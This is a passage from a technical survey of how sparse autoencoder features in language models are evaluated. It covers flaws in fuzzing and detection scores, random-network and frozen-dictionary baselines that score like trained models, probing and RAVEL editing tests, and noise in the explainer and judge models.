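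Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, even without a written description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to pick out the one example that did not activate a feature, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They averaged 78% accuracy when the other examples came from the strongest activations, and did worse with weaker activations, though still well above chance.

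Instructing the explainer to be brief also favors simple descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues further instruct it not to list possible interpretations. These instructions leave little room in the description for exceptions or for two unrelated triggers of the same feature.

Current scores make it hard to tell how much a longer description would add. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) restricted the explainer to a small formal language that can name exact strings, forms of a word and categories such as colors, and can combine them or limit them to a context. These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for two ordinary methods, and scored about as well. Most features may be that simple, but the detection test used random passages, on which qualifications rarely matter, so the scores would be similar even if the longer descriptions contained details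 that the short ones lacked.

### Marked tokens

Explainers usually see the active tokens marked, which draws attention to those words rather than to the context that made the feature active. Fuzzing also marks tokens for the judge. Paulo and colleagues observe that a description can score high on fuzzing by naming the right tokens without the right contexts, as with the linking verbs earlier.

For example, when the judge scores the "bank" feature, the marks in a non-activating passage fall on more or less arbitrary words, such as "the" or "went". The judge can reject the passage because those words are not "bank". Even a passage about a river would mislead the judge only if a mark happened to fall on "bank".

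Marks can also give a description a higher score than it deserves by making the judge's task much easier. One feature that Paulo and colleagues describe as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text in fuzzing, while in simulation it had to work out which parts of a link activated the feature.

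The number of marks can even reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. In activating passages, the code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In non-activating passages, it bases the number of marks on all the active tokens in the activating ones. Non-activating passages therefore have an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in activating passages.

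A rule that was given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, and only counted marks, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model judges, which were given the descriptions, reached 0.838. The one judge Chen could retest, based on Llama 3.1 70B, showed no sign of using this shortcut, since its score changed by only 0.001 when Chen matched the marks in the two kinds of passage. Chen also doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret as evidence about a description when a rule that ignores the description can do better on the same passages.

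Top-and-random samples similarly reward coarse knowledge. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, Chen calculated the simulation score of a predictor given each passage's average activation but no information about individual tokens. This predictor averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions averaged 0.160. A judge can therefore earn credit by recognizing the general subject of the strong passages, even without identifying which words activate the neuron.

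### Passages that should activate a feature but don't

A detection test includes passages that activate the feature, but seldom includes ones that fit the description without activating it. A feature described as "harmful requests" might respond to only some kinds of harmful request and still score well.

Tian and colleagues measured this gap, which they call a lack of sensitivity. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it for new passages with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature, so that a poor description would not count against the feature. In early trials, adding automated descriptions had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

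They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 features that passed their filters, 1,347 had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these high-scoring features:

- 82 (6.1%) were active on at most half of the new passages;
- 23 (1.7%) were active on at most a fifth;
- 8 (0.6%) were active on none.

Most high-scoring features responded to similar text, and the correlation between score and sensitivity across all 2,061 features was 0.24. Three of the eight features with zero sensitivity may have failed to respond because the new passages began with the words meant to activate them, which gave the model no earlier context.

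Poor writing doesn't seem to be the general reason that generated passages fail to activate a feature. Human annotators compared passages with examples that had activated the feature, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the examples, versus 83% of passages that had activated it.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. An SAE can use fewer active features by activating a specific feature in place of a general one, so a "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature is active there. Larger dictionaries can hold more of these specialized features. In the Gemma SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures may overstate sensitivity in the large dictionaries, because the filters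 excluded 79% of the features in the widest SAEs, including rare features and those that needed a longer context.

Low sensitivity also limits what we can learn from an ablation. If the "harmful requests" feature is inactive on half of all harmful requests, setting it to zero changes nothing on that half, even if the model detects all of those requests by other means.

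## Randomly initialized models that score like trained ones

A feature can have a correct description even if training did not produce it. Researchers check for this by comparing the trained model's scores with those from a null model, here a network with random weights.

Suppose 80% of features score above 0.8 in both a trained network and a random one. A score above 0.8 is then no evidence of which network a feature came from. If only 8% of the random network's features scored that high, the same score would favor the trained network ten to one. But equal scores don't show that the trained network's features are unlearned, since two networks can have the same average score with very different features.

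### Saliency maps and edge detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes an influential version of this test for image models. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the learned weights disappear.

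Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. In maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized. The signs of the values in those maps stopped correlating with the originals almost immediately, but a person looking at the maps could easily miss this.

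Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector that uses no trained model. They explain the resemblance with a tiny network that applies one small filter across an image, sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are above zero. That pattern is the same for every pixel in a uniform region but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the weights are random. The map's structure comes from the image and the network's architecture.

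The check is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Using a random network as a null model removes what the network learned but keeps the structure of the data and the architecture, so it is not an empty baseline. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied what transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can do when only the token vectors are trained and all other weights stay random.

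### Five versions of the same network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to automated interpretability. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. In five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on these versions of the network:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomized, including embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
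- **Re-randomized, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its learned vectors for reading tokens and for scoring next tokens.
- **Step 0:** the model's own initial weights, before any training.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random vector for every token each time it occurs.

The control shows what score an explanation can get when there is nothing consistent to describe. If "bank" enters the network as a different vector each time, no feature can reliably respond to it. The re-randomized versions keep the scale of the trained weights because scale affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On standard measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error, these versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did.

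Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE kept the 32 strongest features at every token and had a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations. For the largest model, that is 262,144 features, or about five for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to explain them and to judge the explanations.

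They scored descriptions with fuzzing and detection and reported the area under the ROC curve. Like Delisle and Tan's, this is a ranking score, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Fuzzing and detection scores

At every model size, the trained network and its three random versions had similar fuzzing scores, and the control was near chance. Detection gave the same result. Because the judge sees no marked tokens in detection, the marks can't be the only reason that random networks score well.

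Scores generally rose with model size, except in the control. They fell in later layers in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but showed no such overall decline in the model with 1 billion. In the largest model, the decline was most noticeable in the trained version.

For the largest model, Heap and colleagues also list the scores of 16 features from each version, two from each of eight layers. The fuzzing scores average 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for both re-randomized versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. With so few features, the differences among the first four averages are too small to interpret.

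Individual features show how a random network can score so well. One feature in layer 28 of a re-randomized model is active on the ampersand, and its description scored a perfect 1.000. Another, in layer 24, is active on the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960. By contrast, a feature in layer 28 of the trained model scored 0.713. Its five printed examples all mention Procter & Gamble, but the explainer described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words". The score is lower partly because the explainer missed a pattern that a person would notice quickly.

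Some of the high scores look wrong. A random feature whose printed examples include "couple" and the French "découvrir" seems to be active on the letters "cou", yet its description, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. Either the explainer saw quite different examples or fuzzing gave a bad description a high score, an error that is a problem in trained models too.

The trained and random versions of the models still scored alike when Heap and colleagues changed the setup. In the model with 160 million parameters, they varied the width of the dictionary from 16 to 128 times that of the activations and kept either 16 or 32 features active. For two models, they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

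They also trained deliberately small SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations and four features active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized SAEs did, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score does detect some failures, since it dropped sharply in later layers when an SAE for the same model was trained on only 1 million tokens.

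### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had only simple features, and used token entropy to test this. They took the passages that activated a feature most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and calculated how evenly the total was spread. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature with all its activation on one token has an entropy of $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and the entropy is $8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3$ bits. The shares are based on activation strength, so a few weak activations on other tokens add little entropy. With 90% of the activation on one token and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

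In the trained models entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. The 16 printed features from each version of the largest model show the same pattern, here averaged over the earlier layers (0 to 12) and the later ones (16 to 28):

| Version | Fuzzing, earlier | Fuzzing, later | Entropy, earlier | Entropy, later |
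|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The printed entropies seem to be rescaled rather than in bits, since control features are active on many different tokens and would otherwise have much higher values. Each cell averages only eight features, so the table is weak evidence about fuzzing scores. Entropy in the later layers differs much more, at 0.52 for the trained model and less than 0.1 for all three random ones.

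If the fuzzing pattern in the table is real, the score ranks the random networks above the trained one in the later layers. Subtracting a random network's score as a baseline would not fix this, because the result would be negative in the layers where the trained model's features are most varied.

A feature can have high entropy without being abstract. The control's features have high entropy in every layer because they are active on tokens with nothing in common. Entropy is more informative alongside the score. When Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score for the largest model, the control's features had high entropy and low scores. In the random networks, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Only the trained network also had features with high entropy and high scores, which were active on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. One such feature, in layer 16,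 is active on numbers, mostly in European street addresses, and scored 0.957 with an entropy of 0.41.

A feature that depends on context can also have low entropy. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an early study of SAEs at Anthropic, found more than a hundred features in one dictionary that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing could have zero entropy, just like one that responds to every "the", although the network must use the surrounding text to distinguish a mathematical "the" from any other. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't offer entropy as a direct measure of abstraction.

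### Why a random network has describable features

Text is already sparse before a network processes it. Each position holds one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Write this as a list $z$ that is zero almost everywhere, and let the columns of a matrix $D$ hold one direction for each entry. The activation is then

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. This is the structure that SAEs look for. Now multiply by a weight matrix $W$:

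$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The list $z$ is the same as before, but the directions have changed from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$. As long as $W$ doesn't push different directions too close together, an SAE can find the new directions, and its features will be active on the same inputs. $W$ doesn't need to be learned for this to work. If "vegetables" always enters as the same vector, a fixed random matrix always turns it into the same new vector.

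Real networks also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tried small artificial examples. In one, they compressed 10,000 samples of three sparse quantities into two dimensions, where the samples formed three arms, one for each quantity. After the samples passed through a small random network with a ReLU, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them, as if the network had made the data sparser.

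A larger experiment used 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs with the right settings recovered these features almost perfectly from the original data. A random network's output has no known features to compare against, so the researchers measured how sparse an SAE could be while still explaining a given share of the variance. They ran the same test on Gaussian noise with a matching mean and standard deviation.

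Before passing through the random network, the structured data could be reconstructed much more sparsely than the noise. Afterward, the difference almost disappeared, and both could be reconstructed fairly sparsely. A random network may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve what was already in the data. In tests with real word vectors, both the vectors and matching noise also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

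Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. Consistent inputs seem essential for high interpretability scores. The control, which uses a new vector for every occurrence of a token, also produces activations that an SAE can be trained on, but the resulting descriptions score no better than chance. Sparsity that a network creates from noise would not correspond to anything in the text, so an explainer could not describe it.

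The toy networks also leave out attention and the residual stream, which carries information about the current token directly to later layers. This direct path probably helps explain why single-token features persist even in layer 28 of a random model.

### An earlier test on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained network with a random one in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. The shuffled network's features had a higher median auto-interpretability score than the trained network's, although Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which the scores distinguished the two networks.

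The explanation was again single-token features. Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if it activated most strongly on the same token in all 20 of its strongest examples. The random network had more of these, including features for "span", "file" and "nature", and they activated on the same token even at their weakest, which made them easy to describe and score. Among the remaining features, the trained network's scored higher. The random network's scored about as badly as single neurons, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

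The scores contained information about training, but averaging over all features concealed it. The random network scored higher on that average, but the trained network scored higher when the comparison left out single-token features.

Two other measures favored the trained network. One of the researchers rated features by hand and scored the trained network's higher, partly because the ratings also considered whether a feature's effects on the next token fit its interpretation. In an automated test, Claude read each feature's description and judged which tokens the feature would make more likely. Half of the candidate tokens were ones the feature strongly promotes, and half were random. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's features and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the random network's.

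The output test is a better check on learning because an SAE's training does not use what the model later does with the activations. If a feature's effects also fit its description, the match must come from the model. A random network can respond consistently to "vegetables", but it has not been trained to make related words more likely afterward.

This model had a single layer, so a feature's effect on the next-token scores is easy to read from the weights. In deeper models, a feature's effects often differ in meaning from what activates it, so a low score on such a test would not show that the model had not learned the feature.

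### Chess and Othello

Random networks do less well when the features of interest are not directly visible in the input. Heap and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others, who trained SAEs on language models that process the moves of chess and Othello games. The researchers knew the position of every piece after each move, so they could check features against the actual board without an explainer or a judge. SAEs on the trained models recovered much more of the board than SAEs on random ones.

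A record of moves doesn't state where all the pieces are, so a network has to compute their positions from the sequence, and random weights are very unlikely to do that. In ordinary text, many features are visible in a single token, and a description of those features will score well in almost any network that represents different tokens differently. The board-game results are therefore good evidence that SAEs can find learned features, but weaker evidence about auto-interpretability scores, which the study didn't measure.

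### A narrower claim in the revised paper

Heap and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. They retitled the ICLR 2026 version *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and criticized the scores instead. They are more cautious in that version's abstract than in its title, reporting similar scores "in many settings" and calling the usual metrics useful but insufficient.

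The revised claim fits the evidence better. The entropy results show that SAEs find different kinds of features in trained and random networks, which suggests that SAEs capture something training adds. Heap and colleagues now say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise. They also tested only one family of models and one explainer. A stronger explainer might have recognized the Procter & Gamble feature and raised the trained network's score, but it would not have lowered the score of a feature for the ampersand.

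The random baseline also does not show how much of the trained model's score depends on the SAE having learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues study that question by randomizing parts of the dictionary instead of the model. The revised paper recommends that researchers run random baselines routinely. For the largest Pythia model, each version took about 70 hours on a single GPU, so adding one random network would roughly double a study's GPU time. For the smallest, it would add about an hour.

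## Partly random dictionaries that score like learned ones

Randomizing the language model tests whether a high score requires a trained model. To test whether a high score requires a trained dictionary, researchers keep the trained model and freeze part of the SAE at random values while training the rest. If the score barely falls, a high score is poor evidence that the frozen part needs to be trained.

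### Freezing the decoder or the encoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. In the Frozen Decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns when each feature is active. In the Frozen Encoder, fixed random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the decoder learns which direction to add when the feature is active.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less restrictive. Its directions start random and can move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The encoder has no such constraint.

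The researchers trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each. For Gemma, the dictionary had 73,728 features and the activations had 2,304 dimensions. The two main designs were BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active per token:

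| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. The strict baselines are clearly worse on this measure. The Frozen Decoder leaves nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE, and the Frozen Encoder leaves three and a half times as much.

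Even the Frozen Decoder is only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of drawing the random vectors and used the better one for each baseline. For the Frozen Decoder, they drew vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations, so more of them point in directions where activations vary most. This raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

The abstract compares the baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines' interpretability and editing figures come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but their probing figure matches the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline in the table comes that close to the trained SAEs on both probing and editing.

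### Interpretability scores and the trained encoder

For the interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE, excluding those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. It then judged 100 new passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not.

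The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 may be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored the same trained SAE five times with different random seeds. On SAEBench's version of the test, two single scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. That version samples 1,000 features by default, and a sample of 200 would normally give a noisier average.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a weak test of this score because the score depends on activations, which come from the encoder, and this baseline's encoder is fully trained. The decoder affects the score only by shaping what the encoder learns. A score of 0.87 therefore shows that a trained encoder can produce describable features even when the decoder's directions stay near their random starting points, but not that features with random activation patterns are just as describable.

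The Frozen Encoder tests that directly and does much worse. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30% is a lot when training did not choose what activates the features. As with the random directions in BERT, the activations come from a trained model that places similar texts near one another, so even a random projection can pick out texts with something in common.

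The baselines' best features were not all shallow, either. Korznikov and colleagues hand-picked high-scoring features from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder whose automated descriptions included "words expressing kindness" and "names of sports teams". These examples show that such features can occur, but not how common they are.

### Probing for a known concept

Sparse probing starts with text that researchers have already labeled for some concept, such as reviews marked positive or negative. They find the feature whose average activation differs most between the two groups and train a simple classifier on that feature alone. If the groups are the same size, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

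Karvonen and colleagues ran the probes on single coordinates of the model's activations, without an SAE, which gives a better baseline than guessing. They report an accuracy of 0.65 in this layer of Gemma. The Frozen Encoder (0.638) and the Soft-Frozen Decoder (0.659) score about the same, and the trained SAE scores only 0.07 higher than this baseline. Much of the trained SAE's apparent success is therefore available from the raw activations.

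Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This explanation fits the results for one feature better than those for five, where the trained SAE leads the Frozen Decoder by 0.05 and the other two baselines by about 0.12. They interpret the five-feature results as a sign that frozen dictionaries are worse at combining complementary features. In layer 19, however, the trained SAE leads all three baselines even with one feature, by 0.048 to 0.084.

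### Moving Tokyo's country into Paris

The third measure in the abstract is a causal test, and so ought to be harder to pass by accident. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, designed it to find out whether a method can change one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone. Suppose the aim is to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan, while still treating its language as French. The version for SAEs in SAEBench works like this:

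1. The model reads a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo. The SAE encodes the activation at each city's name, which gives two lists of feature activations, $h_P$ and $h_T$.
2. A mask $m$, with a 0 or 1 for each feature, selects which values to copy from Tokyo: $h' = (1 - m) \odot h_P + m \odot h_T$, where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry.
3. The decoder turns $h'$ back into an activation, which replaces the original one at "Paris". The model then completes prompts such as "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak".

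The Cause score is the share of country prompts that now get Tokyo's answer. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes that keep the answer for Paris. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

An edit that changes nothing has a Cause score of about 0 and an Isolation score of about 1, which average to 0.5. Copying the whole activation from Tokyo changes the language as well as the country, so it has a high Cause score but a low Isolation score. Huang and colleagues found that replacing the whole activation scored about 40% in Llama 2 7B. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 in Gemma with directions trained specifically for the task.

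The differences between the dictionaries look larger when scores are measured from 0.5. In layer 12, the trained SAE gains 0.220 over that baseline, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches it with 0.228. The Frozen Encoder gains 0.141, about two thirds as much as the trained SAE, and the Frozen Decoder gains only 0.054, about a quarter as much. In this layer, the test can separate learned directions from strictly random ones, but not from mildly constrained ones.

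In the other two settings, the trained SAE hardly works, scoring 0.512 in layer 19 of Gemma and 0.533 in Llama. The baselines in these settings score between 0.49 and 0.52, but the close match means little because almost nothing has been edited. One possible reason for the low scores is that by these layers the model has already moved information about the city to later positions in the text, so changing the activation at the city's name comes too late. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) gives this explanation for a drop after layer 7 of that model, which affected even directions trained for the task.

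### What a trained mask can assemble

The mask helps explain how a partly random dictionary can pass a causal test. Karvonen and colleagues train it on 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target attribute and half leaving other attributes unchanged. This training searches for any set of features that together produce the right answers, so none of them has to represent "country" on its own.

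Here is a small example. Let $u$ be the direction a model uses for a city's country and $v$ the one for its language, at right angles and of length 1. A dictionary has neither, but it does have two mixtures:

$$d_1 = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If both features are more active for Tokyo than for Paris by the same amount $a$, copying both adds

$$a d_1 + a d_2 = \sqrt{2}\, a\, u$$

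The language parts cancel, so only the country changes. Copying either feature alone would have shifted both attributes equally. The pair passes the test, but it would be wrong to describe either feature as "the country a city is in".

In practice, masks do select large sets of features. Chaudhary and Geiger, whose masking method SAEBench adopted, examined an OpenAI SAE for layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. To change a city's country but not its continent, the mask swapped 1.5% of the dictionary's features and left another 0.6% active but unchanged, so it swapped about 70% of the active features. It scored 73%, compared with 71% for a mask over the ordinary coordinates of the activation and 94% for directions trained on the task. The other three SAEs they tested at that layer scored between 43% and 59%.

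A successful intervention therefore shows that the features, at least as a set, can affect the output. It does not show that the dictionary has divided the model's activity into the right parts, because a supervised search can build a working edit from the wrong parts.

More precise measurement would not solve this. RAVEL is among the least noisy measures Chanin examined, with a smallest reliable difference of 0.004 for repeated scores of one SAE, but Chanin notes that a repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other SAE measures against artificial data in which the true features are known. He could not do this for RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit, or for the interpretability score, which needs real text. Random baselines are a substitute for that check.

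### How random is a direction at 0.8?

Korznikov and colleagues read the success of the Soft-Frozen Decoder as evidence that standard measures can look good without meaningful feature directions. This depends on how much the constraint prevents the SAE from learning. Write a direction at the limit of the constraint as

$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, w$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $w$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The squared length of $d$ is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Training can therefore choose 36% of it freely, among 2,303 remaining dimensions.

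If $w$ is the direction of a real feature of the model, the Soft-Frozen direction $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. That is nearly 30 times the typical size of the similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Calling $d$ random therefore understates what it can learn.

Korznikov and colleagues reply with a probability argument. The constraint confines each direction to a small cap around its starting point. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature's direction falling inside any of the 73,728 caps is below $10^{-315}$. This means the dictionary almost certainly can't contain the exact direction, but it doesn't rule out one with a similarity of 0.6. In their synthetic experiment, they count a feature as recovered only at a similarity of 0.8 or above, a standard the Soft-Frozen Decoder would fail.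 Directions below 0.8 can still be useful for editing, especially when a mask combines many of them.

They chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had moved little. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the similarities to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. These results support their suspicion that SAEs gain most of their reconstruction quality without moving far from a random start. The baseline allows roughly as much movement as the ordinary SAE made in the first tenth of its training, so it is more like an SAE whose decoder stopped training early than one whose decoder never trained.

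As with random networks, the matching scores are a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but they do not show that trained SAEs have failed to find them.

In an appendix on image models, Korznikov and colleagues avoided the problem of the trained encoder by using SAEs whose weights were all random. They compared these with SAEs of the same shape trained on four layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They chose features active less than 0.1% of the time and displayed images at four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. The comparison has no scores, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a feature's images belong together, and it can't show how often a random feature looks meaningful.

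### 3,200 known features

A synthetic experiment avoids this uncertainty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each with its own direction, and trained four SAE designs on those activations. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

In the more realistic setting, a few features were common and most were rare. Three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which learns nested groups of features), explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Each recovered between 224 and 288 features, which were among the most common.

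The high explained variance and the low recovery are less contradictory than they look. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i$, roughly as words do in ordinary text. The 288 most common features then account for this share of all occurrences:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{288} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{3200} 1/i} \approx \frac{6.24}{8.65} \approx 0.72$$

If all features had similar strength, an SAE could explain about 72% of the variance by learning only the most common 9% of them. The exact share depends on the distribution, but explained variance always gives more weight to common features than to rare ones. This matters if researchers want to use SAEs to find something a model does only occasionally.

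Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same three designs did even worse when all features were equally common. Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the features, or one in 3,200, and the other two were no better. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9%. It also recovered the most when some features were rarer than others, at 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues discount this exception. They suggest that TopK's simpler activation rule may be more stable on artificial data, and they point out that its frozen versions again score close to the fully trained one on real activations. But the second argument relies on measures they have just shown to be unreliable. If those measures can't distinguish learned features from partly random ones, TopK may have learned real features from real text despite the similar scores.

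TopK also recovered features best on harder artificial data. The original experiment made features occur independently of one another, which real features probably don't. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides data with correlated features and hierarchies, where a specific feature can occur only if a more general one does. Korznikov and colleagues ran all four designs on it. With 100 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.825 for TopK and between 0.375 and 0.499 for the others. Explained variance ranged from 0.840 to 0.947. The choice of design affects recovery, at least on artificial data, so the failure of three designs is weak evidence about all SAEs.

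### From SAEs to their evaluation

Korznikov and colleagues drew that broader conclusion in the February 2026 version of their paper. Its abstract gave the recovery rate as 9% for SAEs in general, without mentioning TopK, and concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract published at ICML 2026 reports the low recovery for three of four designs and concludes instead that current measures are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The current version of the paper, from November, also presents the result as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

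It also proposes that anyone introducing a new design train all three baselines on the same data, score them on the same measures, and repeat with several random seeds where possible. They would then compare the gaps on each measure instead of giving a single pass or fail. Each SAE in the paper's experiments took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the three baselines would add about a day and a half of computing for each design tested at that scale.

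## Errors and instability in the explainer and the judge

Random baselines test whether a high score requires a learned feature, but not whether the two language models that produce the score make mistakes. The explainer can misidentify a pattern, and the judge can misapply a correct description or score the same feature differently on new passages.

### Bias and noise

Bias pushes scores in the same direction every time. An explainer that names the foreground of an image when the feature tracks the background is biased, for example. Noise is the variation that appears when researchers repeat a test. A score $s$ combines the two:

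$$s = \theta + b + e$$

Here $\theta$ is how well the description really fits, $b$ is the bias, and $e$ is noise that averages to zero. Averaging 25 independent repetitions cuts the typical size of $e$ to a fifth but leaves $b$ unchanged.

Noise of this kind favors no type of feature on average, but bias favors shallow features if $b$ is higher for them. Random errors in the judge's individual answers can create such a bias. A judge makes more errors when the description is "sarcastic praise" than when it is "the word 'bank'", so a correct description of the harder feature will score lower on average, no matter how many times researchers repeat the test.

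### Varying the corpus, draw, explainer and wording

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much scores change when researchers change one part of the procedure at a time. The tests used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with 100 to 267 features in each condition. The researchers varied four things:

- **Corpus:** two general web collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
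- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the judge. The researchers used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a score called purity. The judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and purity is high if the passages that express it activate the feature most strongly.

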